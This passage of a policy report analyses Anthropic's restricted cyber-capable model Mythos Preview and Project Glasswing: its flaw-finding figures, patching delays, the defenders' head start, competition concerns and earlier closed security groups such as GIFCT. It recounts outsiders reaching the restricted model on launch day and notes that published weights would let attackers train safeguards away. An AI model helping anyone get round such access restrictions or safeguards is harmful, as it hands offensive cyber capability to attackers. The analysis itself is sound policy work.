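OpenAI also gives some users more access than others, both through Trusted Access for Cyber and in its September 2026 release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic moved to this arrangement only after first withholding a whole model, including its uses outside security.

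Neither company needs a rival's consent to admit a user. Rivals are most clearly involved in Glasswing, through the sharing between its members.

### What the model has found

The premise that Mythos Preview finds flaws faster than people has the most evidence, though much of it comes from Anthropic and its partners. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. In its May results, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

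The October figures were much larger. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic took the partner figure from a survey of some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders mostly cannot see the code covered by the survey, so the 129,000 is a company claim, and the fivefold estimate is an extrapolation from it.

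The evidence from open-source scanning is better because Anthropic pays outside security firms to check samples of the results. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard. The earlier figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* and, for patches, from the Atlantic Council.

| Open-source flaws | May to June 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Basis of the figure |
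|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | Claude models' own findings, before any review |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | Anthropic's records; includes flaws that no firm reviewed |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Anthropic's count of fixes released |

By November the firms had confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first, so the rate may differ for the rest. Confirmed flaws can also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The model also tends to overstate severity. By May, outside firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or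 critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62%.

Results look worse when no person reviews a report before it goes out. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 published reports that Anthropic's automated scanner sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. Curl is a single, unusually well-examined project, so these results do not overturn the firms' 94%, but they suggest that human reviewers had been saving maintainers a lot of work.

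VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, has also counted 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) that it can credit to Anthropic. These are about 0.5% of this year's total, and attackers are known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But flaws that defenders repair before anyone attacks them also count as unexploited, and most of Anthropic's findings do not have a public entry yet, so the low count could reflect either an exaggerated danger or a successful head start for defenders.

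The security writer Bruce Schneier raises a narrower objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He accepts that the model finds many flaws but says it is "just not true" that it finds them better than other models do. Some independent evidence contradicts him. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. XBOW, a security company, called it a significant step up from all existing models on the company's own test of web exploits. But being first on such tests is weak evidence of how long a model will stay ahead.

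### Why patching time matters as much as finding time

A flaw stays dangerous until maintainers have confirmed and fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws in a program at once. The maintainers can fix five a week, and users take four weeks to install each fix. If attackers get an equivalent model after 17 weeks, about four months, users will have installed only the 65 fixes that were ready by week 13, leaving 35 flaws open. Finding the flaws faster would not help, but if the maintainers worked twice as fast, all 100 would be closed with three weeks to spare.

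Open-source projects have run into this problem, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only patched flaws. Between the two dates in the table, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. More than two-thirds of the reports were less than six months old, so many patches may still come.

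VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the public ledger that accompanies Anthropic's dashboard, compared with 629 on the dashboard itself. The lower count would make the patched share about 4%. Duplicate entries also jumped from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. This mostly reflects Anthropic correcting its own double counting, since it defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of its own findings. VulnCheck takes the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while the reports were pending, which is probably wrong.

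Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used a generally available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies owning the code, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal process for reporting flaws. The premise that defenders can fix enough flaws in time is therefore much more plausible for a firm like Microsoft than for a library maintained by three volunteers, though Microsoft's products may contain that library.

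Anthropic's support only partly addresses this bottleneck. At launch it offered up to 25 times as much in model credits as in cash for open-source groups, and the $35 million fund it announced in August also consists of credits. Credits can help maintainers draft and test patches, but they do not pay for the time people spend deciding whether to trust a patch.

A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Anthropic warns that models of this class reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. A hospital that can update its equipment only during scheduled maintenance may therefore be in more danger just after a patch appears than before. Fortune similarly argued in April that the speed at which AI finds and exploits flaws may leave defenders exposed.

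Labs are responding to this pressure in different ways. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default for fixing a flaw. Anthropic will cut its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Once the deadline passes, it may publish the details even if no fix exists. Google's security researchers will reach the same 30-day deadline in January 2028.

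A shorter disclosure deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, because secrecy protects nobody and publication lets users take precautions. If attackers would not have found the flaw, publishing it early reveals it to them. Anthropic has already had to give maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that passed the current 90-day limit. The right deadline depends on how long other people's models will take to find the same flaws.

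### How long the head start lasts

A rival lab can build an equally capable model without helping attackers, as long as its safeguards work. Publishing the model's weights would help attackers much more, since they could run it privately and train its safeguards away. The length of the defenders' head start therefore depends on whether rival models have working safeguards and whether their weights are published.

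Closed rivals caught up quickly. By late May, seven weeks after Glasswing began, The Decoder noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview on most of the exploit tests that Anthropic cited, and was already publicly available. Meserole testified in June that a version of GPT-5.5 had also solved one of the UK institute's test ranges, though Mythos Preview had completed two. On this evidence, Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed rival lasted two months at most. Many partners had a little longer to work, because they had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

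Models with published weights took longer. In July the UK institute estimated that two leading ones were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Counting from 7 April, that lag would put a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. The estimate describes a general lag on test tasks, so a model that was an unusually large advance could take longer to match. Real attacks also require things the tests may leave out, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection.

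In June Anthropic gave a longer forecast, expecting many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It later seemed less confident of a long lead. When it shortened its deadlines in November, it explained that if one model could find a flaw, another was increasingly likely to find it too, and that the old assumption that rediscovery was unlikely no longer held.

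Attackers are already using AI for this kind of work. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Google reported finding an exposed server with an attacker's tool for researching flaws and developing exploits for them. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* adds that Google had earlier confirmed the first real attack to use an AI-developed exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Neither case shows that attackers had anything as good as Mythos Preview, but they do not need to match it to exploit easier flaws.

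Based on these figures, defenders should probably plan for a head start of about four months and not rely on having longer. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. Large vendors had enough time to fix many of their own products during the head start, but open-source projects did not have enough time to deal with the reports they received.

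Each new model can also give defenders another head start. In October Anthropic said that an unreleased research model had combined flaws into working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. In Chrome it linked four flaws so that just loading a web page launched a program outside the browser's protective barrier. The software makers had fixes available before Anthropic published, as a head start should allow. But Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* noted that the results came from Anthropic itself, with no evidence that anyone independent had repeated the tests.

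### Whether the restriction holds

The restriction on Mythos Preview failed on its first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private chat group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, gained access to the model on 7 April. The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor, to work out where the model was. More than two weeks later, the group still had access. Tech Brew (2026) contrasted this with CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, which did not yet have the model.

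The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. David Lindner, security chief at the software security firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, though a state agency would have more reason than the chat group to keep its access quiet.

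Lindner also argues, more persuasively, that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. At an organisation with 25 users, it is about 2.5%. The tiers' limits on user numbers therefore make sense. Admitting more organisations does more good, but it also raises the overall risk that an attacker gets in.

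A leak of this kind does less damage than the theft of a model's weights. The intruders used a model running on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so Anthropic could monitor them and cut off their access once it knew about them. Someone with the weights could run the model indefinitely. Anthropic now requires members to let it keep records of their use, with some exemptions, and to replace access keys at least every seven days. Members attest to many of the other controls themselves, and controls on members would not have covered the contractor where the breach began.

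### The defenders and researchers left outside

Many organisations that need protection have no realistic chance of joining the most trusted group. In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Choosing recipients by how many people an attack on them could harm is a sensible way to ration scarce access, and their patches also protect others. A small clinic benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but that doesn't fix flaws in the booking system that a local firm wrote for the clinic. An attacker with an equivalent model could search that system as easily as any other.

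Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit smaller companies disproportionately, because they may struggle to keep up. The October tiers help somewhat, since individuals and small firms can now apply for Defense Access. Independent researchers still cannot get Red Team Access, which covers developing exploits. Without a working exploit, it can be hard to convince a sceptical vendor that a flaw is serious. Until August, outsiders also had only weaker or more heavily restricted models. That delay left some systems unexamined, apart from any harm it may have done to competitors of the chosen firms.

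Outside researchers also can't easily check whether the danger justified the delay. Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and in effect asks for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it partly addresses the objection by publishing a hash of the written details of each flaw, then revealing the details after the deadline. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had recorded those details when it published the hash. This guards against inventing or rewriting findings afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that only a restricted model could have found it.

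The security argument depends mostly on whether only a restricted model could have found these flaws. If public models can find most of them in the same code, attackers can too, and restricting Mythos Preview mainly delayed the more sophisticated attacks it makes possible. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and exploit flaws less effectively. Researchers could test this by running public models trained before the flaws were disclosed on the unpatched version of each program. The flaws those models missed would be a fair measure of what the restriction kept from attackers.

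## How a security restriction can favour incumbents

Restricting a model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from lawful businesses, including some that compete with the organisations that have access to it. A restriction can therefore strengthen large companies even if the lab imposed it only for safety.

### Singh's argument and the objections to it

Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale, made this case against Project Glasswing within weeks of its launch. Her article, *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, appeared in April 2026 in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. She accepts that advanced models pose real security risks but warns that the partnership could become a front for an illegal cartel. Apart from the law, her argument has five premises:

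1. Access to Mythos Preview is a valuable input.
2. The partners compete with firms that do not have it.
3. Those firms cannot get a substitute.
4. The partners' advantage outlasts the restriction.
5. A less exclusive arrangement would have been safe enough.

She wants regulators to investigate whether a wider arrangement would have been safe, and does not claim to have shown that it would. She also wants the members to ask the US Department of Justice whether it would challenge their arrangement, but does not call for them to disband. In another paper, which ProMarket summarised, she argues that courts should weigh the harms and benefits of such "prosocial cartels" rather than grant them immunity.

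Access to the model is clearly valuable, but members still have to fix the flaws it finds. Black Duck's *AI Security Threats*, a blog post by a company that sells code-scanning tools, argues that finding flaws has never been the hardest part of security. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said much the same in IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*. She thought it an open question how much the programme would help organisations with fewer resources, because many find patching very difficult. That difficulty makes access less useful to a water company with two programmers but hardly affects Microsoft, so it may concentrate the benefit among the largest members.

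Whether the partners compete with excluded firms depends on the product. Singh's main example is Google, which can secure systems such as its browser while competitors wait. But Apple and Microsoft, which make Safari and Edge, are launch partners, and Mozilla used the model on Firefox. Brave, Opera and several other small browsers run on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, so they receive many of Google's fixes too. Her other example, CrowdStrike, is stronger because smaller security firms compete with it directly and each firm's products contain code that nobody else will repair. Many of the organisations that joined in June, such as power and water suppliers, have few competitors.

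The claim that outsiders had no substitute was reasonable in April but much weaker by June, when OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Anthropic's restricted model. *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026) added that OpenAI was testing a specialised cyber version. This second restricted model would help firms that Anthropic had turned away only if OpenAI admitted them. If both labs prefer large, well-known organisations, the same firms will be excluded from both programmes. A public model that is nearly as good is a better substitute because firms can buy it without approval.

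The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, but this does not settle whether a wider arrangement would have been safe from the start. Perhaps Anthropic could have admitted the newcomers in April, or perhaps it needed those weeks to vet them and learn from the first group. Anthropic said in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. A better test is whether Anthropic could have built in April the arrangement it introduced in August, which put the model inside security products. If so, it excluded more defenders than security required, but only Anthropic knows how long the engineering took.

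### A worked example of absolute gain and relative loss

In a hypothetical example, two companies sell hospitals competing payroll programs that use the same open-source software. One company, the insider, has access to a restricted model, and the other, the outsider, does not. Each company's own code contains 1,000 flaws, as does the shared software. Programmers fix 25% of the remaining flaws each month with the model and 3% without it. Someone with access to the model also works on the shared software.

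After six months, about 18% of flaws (0.75⁶) remain in code that the model has helped to repair, compared with about 83% (0.97⁶) in other code. A hospital is exposed to flaws in both its supplier's program and the shared software.

| After six months | Company's own code | Shared software | Total facing its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either company, with no programme | 833 | 833 | 1,666 |
| Insider, with the programme | 178 | 178 | 356 |
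| Outsider, with the programme | 833 | 178 | 1,011 |

The programme leaves the outsider's customers with 39% fewer flaws than they would otherwise have, but it also puts the outsider at a commercial disadvantage. Without the programme, a hospital comparing the two products would find them equally secure, but now the outsider's product has nearly three times as many flaws as the other. Anthropic's claim that everyone is safer and the outsider's complaint that it is losing ground would both be true.

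The size of both effects depends on a few assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Insider's total | Outsider's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 356 | 1,011 | 655 |
| The outsider gets an equivalent model after two months | 356 | 476 | 120 |
| Maintainers still fix only 3% of shared flaws a month | 1,011 | 1,666 | 655 |
| Shared software contains 1,800 flaws, each company's code 200 | 356 | 487 | 131 |
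| Shared software contains 200 flaws, each company's code 1,800 | 356 | 1,535 | 1,179 |

If a substitute becomes available after two months, the gap shrinks by more than four-fifths, so the speed with which closed rivals caught up is strong evidence against Singh's conclusion. But slow repair of shared software eliminates the outsider's absolute gain without changing the gap. The assumed repair rate of 3% a month may be close to the real one. It would fix 17% of flaws in six months, and by November maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them, though many of those reports were recent.

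The mix of shared and private code probably varies by industry. *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that proprietary software holds far more undiscovered flaws than open-source software because outsiders have never reviewed it. Its examples include medical devices and industrial controllers. If this is right, makers of such products gain little from repairs to shared code, and being outside the programme harms them more than it would harm a company that builds its product mainly from open-source parts.

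Both tables also compare the programme with leaving the model unused. An excluded company would prefer to compare it with general release, under which both firms would end with 356 flaws. But general release would give attackers the model from the first day, when each hospital faced 2,000 flaws. For the excluded company's customers, the flaws open at the start of each of the six months add up to about 6,580 "flaw-months" of exposure under general release and 8,860 under the restriction, about 35% more. If having the model makes attackers more than 35% more likely to exploit any given flaw, those customers are safer during the six months under the restriction, even though it excludes their supplier.

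The comparison may reverse if attackers get an equivalent model in the seventh month, because the outsider's customers would then have 1,011 open flaws instead of 356. Singh similarly warns that excluded firms may be more vulnerable once the model becomes public. A lab could reduce this problem by giving outsiders access some weeks before any general release.

### How an advantage can outlast the restriction

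A lead in repairing flaws shrinks once everyone has the same tools. If the outsider in the original example gets the model after six months and fixes 25% of its remaining flaws each month, the gap of 655 flaws falls to about 117 in another six months. The insider would keep a larger advantage only if it used its early access to gain something the outsider could not later get by scanning its own code.

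Access to the model may help incumbents build better products. Glasswing's members use it to write patches and to check new code before release, and Anthropic has suggested that such models could also rebuild old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Rebuilding a program this way improves it permanently and may also make it easier to add features. Security vendors can go further and sell what they have learned. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a tool made by the vendor Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos. Most allowed an attacker to run code on a machine without logging in. A vendor that started building such a tool in April would have had months to refine it before most competitors could begin. Singh would ask regulators to check that partners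 use the model only to make systems more resilient and not to improve what they sell, but for a security company the two are nearly the same.

Buyers may also trust insiders more. A hospital's purchasing manager cannot count the flaws in a payroll program, so she may treat a supplier's place in a well-known security programme as evidence of quality. She would be right at first, because the insider's program is safer. But a contract signed during those months may run for years, and she may still prefer the insider after the difference has almost disappeared. Anthropic named its launch partners but declined to name the organisations that joined in June, so the publicity mainly helped companies that buyers already knew.

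Standards can exclude small firms even when every firm has access to the model. Anthropic hopes that Glasswing will move institutions towards new "operating norms", and Singh worries that the members' best practices will become the standard that every supplier must meet. If customers started to require a daily scan of the size described earlier, which cost $375 at Mythos Preview's prices, a supplier would pay about $137,000 a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 14% for one with sales of $1 million.

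Falling prices would make such a standard less of a barrier. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has dropped 97% since the end of 2024. A similar fall would cut the annual bill to about $4,100. It would not cut the cost of staff to read the results, and small firms often lack such staff. Labs can shape standards for models in a similar way. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, an unsigned commentary, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

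Finally, members may learn about each other's plans. Suppose a chip maker warns other members about a flaw in a processor it has not yet released. A competing chip maker can use the warning to protect its own systems, but it also learns what the processor contains and perhaps that the processor will be late. It might then keep its own prices high for another quarter. This would harm customers as well as excluded firms, and the harm would continue after the flaw is fixed because the competitor would still have the information. Singh warns that private exchanges among so many powerful firms could align their market behaviour. Members could avoid much of the risk by withholding product names and dates that others don't need for a repair, but Anthropic has not published any rule requiring this.

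### Financial ties between Anthropic and its partners

A lab might favour a partner that pays it, supplies it or owns part of it. Anthropic disclosed many such ties on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public. Some of the figures below come from that filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* with calculations by Bloomberg. The others come from contracts attached to the filing, which *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examined. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom were all launch partners in Glasswing.

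| Partner | Money for Anthropic | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic has committed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more on conditions | Roughly 9%, plus notes that could convert into about 11% more | At least $110 billion for computing through 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion invested, $20 billion more tied to performance targets | At least 6.6% | At least $114.5 billion for computing through 2033 |
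| Microsoft | Also an investor, but Bloomberg gives no amount | Bloomberg gives no figure | $44.9 billion for computing |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes that cover chip rent | None reported | $161.2 billion in equipment leases |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers and develop or sell competing models. Sales through these three companies made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total revenue for that half-year was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so about $7.8 billion came through the three companies.

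The investors' formal power is limited. Most owners of Anthropic's non-voting shares are strategic business partners. Once the offering is complete, a company owned by the founders is to hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Google's shares therefore do not let it vote a competitor out of Glasswing. But a supplier can have influence without votes if its customer would struggle to leave, and Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming". It also warned that relying on a few such companies could create conflicts of interest, that they can see its prices and commercial terms, and that they might favour their own models.

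These ties give the partners mixed incentives. If a narrow programme lowers Anthropic's value by $100 million, a shareholder with 6.6% loses $6.6 million. Google would still gain overall if excluding its competitors were worth more than that to its own products. But Google also profits when Anthropic sells its models widely, because it earns fees from reselling Claude and rents out the chips that run it. The performance targets attached to Google's funding might also encourage Anthropic to sell more widely. Outsiders cannot tell how strongly, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, according to Rijo. US rules allow this for confidential terms that the company considers immaterial.

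Broadcom makes chips and software that run much of the world's infrastructure, which is a good security reason to include it in Glasswing. The timing could still raise suspicion that Anthropic rewards its financiers, because Broadcom's note agreement took effect on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Glasswing with Broadcom as a partner. However, a large contract does not guarantee a place, since Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which is not among the named partners.

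Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI according to AI Central, was among the first to use Anthropic's restricted model. Microsoft's inclusion makes it less likely that Anthropic chose its partners simply to weaken OpenAI, its closest competitor. It also lets Microsoft see both labs' work, which a smaller cloud company could not do.

Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that relationships between large platforms and AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, in which the platforms supply money and computing power and the developers build the models. This plausibly explains why Anthropic needs Amazon and Google. It does not settle whether Anthropic should give them a restricted model before their competitors, since Anthropic could buy the same chips without doing so.

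### GPT-2 and the charge of pretext

Singh reports that some critics go further than her competition argument, suspecting that the danger was exaggerated and that the secrecy around Mythos was a marketing gimmick. She recalls that AI firms have a history of "crying wolf". The timing makes the critics' suspicion somewhat plausible. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its share-offering documents, and the next day it announced the expansion of Glasswing. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* had already suggested in April that the launch could define the company as it approached a share offering.

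Partners with a stake in Anthropic also gain when investors value it more highly. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Glasswing cannot explain those gains, since the quarter ended a week before the launch, but they show how much Amazon can gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. A company preparing to sell shares would still have good reason to restrict a dangerous model, so the motive and the timing do not show whether Anthropic was honest about the risk.

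Singh cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as a precedent for a false alarm. The model could continue almost any passage of text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released only a small version at first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model that November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the large-scale harms it had warned about did not follow.

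OpenAI's 2019 restriction is evidence that a lab can overestimate a danger. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic with other former employees, so the people forecasting danger at the two companies overlap. The restriction is weaker evidence that the safety concern was a pretext. OpenAI had no commercial language model to protect in early 2019, and nine months later it gave the full model away, which a company using a safety scare to hold back competitors would not normally do.

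The evidence of danger also differs. OpenAI was predicting how people would use convincing text, while Anthropic could show working attacks on software, and outside firms later confirmed most of the flaws they reviewed. GPT-2's record is therefore a good reason to discount Anthropic's forecasts of future harm, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's model could find flaws. The competitive stakes are higher, however, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some companies and not to their competitors, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-2 from nearly everybody. If Anthropic has overestimated the danger, its mistake harms outsiders more than OpenAI's did.

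### Telling a security restriction from a commercial one

A lab can have both motives, so it is more useful to look at what it does. The table lists behaviour that one motive would explain more easily than the other.

| What to observe | Fits security better | Fits commerce better | Glasswing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Organisations whose failure would harm most people | Investors, large customers and firms that agree not to compete | Anthropic cites the people an attack could affect, but has not named most members |
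| What members may do | Find and repair flaws | Develop new features or compare products with competitors' | Defensive work, some of which also improves products |
| When the restriction loosens | When safeguards improve or attackers can get an equivalent | When members have secured their customers | Wider membership and a safeguarded public version in June, indirect access in August, individual applications in October |
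| What the lab gives up | Sales it could have made | Little, perhaps because it lacks the chips to serve everyone | No general sale of Mythos Preview |
| What reaches outsiders | Reports, patches and lessons | Publicity about the members | Over 5,000 reports to open-source maintainers, 629 patches by November |

Lost sales are some evidence that a developer is not restricting a model just for marketing, because they cost it money. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Keeping a new model off general sale for two months could therefore use up a third of its best-selling period. The lost sales would be smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers anyway. Figures for its spare capacity in April would help to show whether it did.

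The timing mostly supports Anthropic's case. It began to widen access within about two weeks of reports that a publicly available rival model had nearly caught up, and continued to do so during the year. The choice of members is harder to defend on public evidence. Singh asked in April how Anthropic had decided which companies operate critical infrastructure. The later criterion of harm to 100 million people does not explain why one security vendor was in the first group and another was not.

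### Evidence of competitive harm so far

No public evidence yet shows that Glasswing caused an outsider to lose a customer, raised a price or drove a firm out of a market. Competition officials have not reached a view. In September, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Security companies' shares fell in March, but this does not show harm from exclusion, because the fall came before the programme and affected future partners as well as firms that Anthropic did not name. Black Duck, which was not a named launch partner, called the restriction "prudent".

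This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Businesses often buy security software on contracts of a year or more, so many customers have not yet had a chance to switch. A vendor that loses a sale may also never learn that the buyer preferred a Glasswing member. Researchers could look for the effect in sales where CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks competed against vendors without access. If access mattered, the two partners would have won a larger share of those sales after April, and their advantage should have started to shrink in August, when other vendors could start using the model. But researchers would first have to know which vendors had access, and Anthropic has not disclosed most of the names.

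## What earlier closed security groups show

Project Glasswing is less than a year old, so it cannot yet show how a closed group affects outsiders in the long term. Four arrangements in computing have longer records. Each gave some companies security information that others got later or not at all, for reasons like those the AI labs now give.

### GIFCT's database of extremist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, after European legislators threatened new laws on terrorist material online. Its members share hashes of such material through a common database. A company that finds a recruitment video can compute a hash from it and add the hash to the database. When someone uploads the same video to another member's site, that site's software finds the match, and staff can review the video. The companies do not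 share the video itself or any details about the person who posted it.

GIFCT uses two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel, so it identifies only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture does, so it can catch a cropped or compressed copy, but it may also match an innocent picture that looks similar.

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic joined that year, and X, formerly Twitter, left. Among other things, applicants must ban terrorist content, handle complaints and appeals, regularly publish figures on what they remove and commit to respecting human rights. GIFCT's staff help them meet these conditions for free. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, GIFCT has membership conditions that a small company can realistically meet.

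Small members may also gain the most. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man ran from Poland. Islamic State supporters used it for propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove all Arabic content. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic solution. GIFCT also coordinates members' responses when an attacker livestreams violence. A Tech Policy Press article calls this coordination a "marked improvement" on the late 2010s.

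Douek, a legal scholar, is nevertheless one of GIFCT's best-known critics. She uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or people "without adequate oversight". Mistakes spread among GIFCT members much as they would among AI labs that block the same accounts. If a company wrongly adds a video to the database, other members are likely to remove it too, and the user who posted it cannot find out which company added it. Members don't have to remove matching content, but small ones rarely have the staff to check every match, so they often adopt a large company's judgement. The public may see the same decision on many sites and assume each site reached it independently.

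Her examples show how easily such judgements go wrong. YouTube deleted over a hundred thousand videos from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of human rights abuses. A French government unit asked the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. But a single company or agency made each of these mistakes, so they don't show how often GIFCT's database is wrong. A closer parallel is from 2008, when a British watchdog mistakenly added a Scorpions album cover to its shared list of child abuse images. Internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users temporarily couldn't edit any Wikipedia page.

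A closed database can also raise suspicions that companies are using it against competitors. In 2022 Facebook received a subpoena concerning an allegation that OnlyFans had used GIFCT to get competitors' accounts censored on Instagram. Both companies said the allegation had no merit, but outsiders could not inspect the database to check.

GIFCT changed a lot after criticism, but slowly. In a letter published by CDT (2020), an American digital rights group, civil society organisations complained of a persistent lack of transparency and warned that governments could use their seats on GIFCT's advisory committee to censor people without legal process. GIFCT then paid BSR, a consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights. In the resulting *Human Rights Assessment*, Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) found that only the company that had added a hash could remove it. They recommended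 human review before a company adds a hash, an appeals process at every company that uses the database, and a yearly outside review with the power to challenge entries.

They also warned that the database might discriminate against Muslims, because it had focused on groups the United Nations lists as linked to al-Qaida or Islamic State. GIFCT (2021) responded by widening its definitions to cover other attackers' manifestos and, later, types of behaviour. This made the database less one-sided but also let members block more. By the end of 2025, "glorification of terrorist acts", a category Douek calls notoriously vague, made up about 76% of the behavioural labels.

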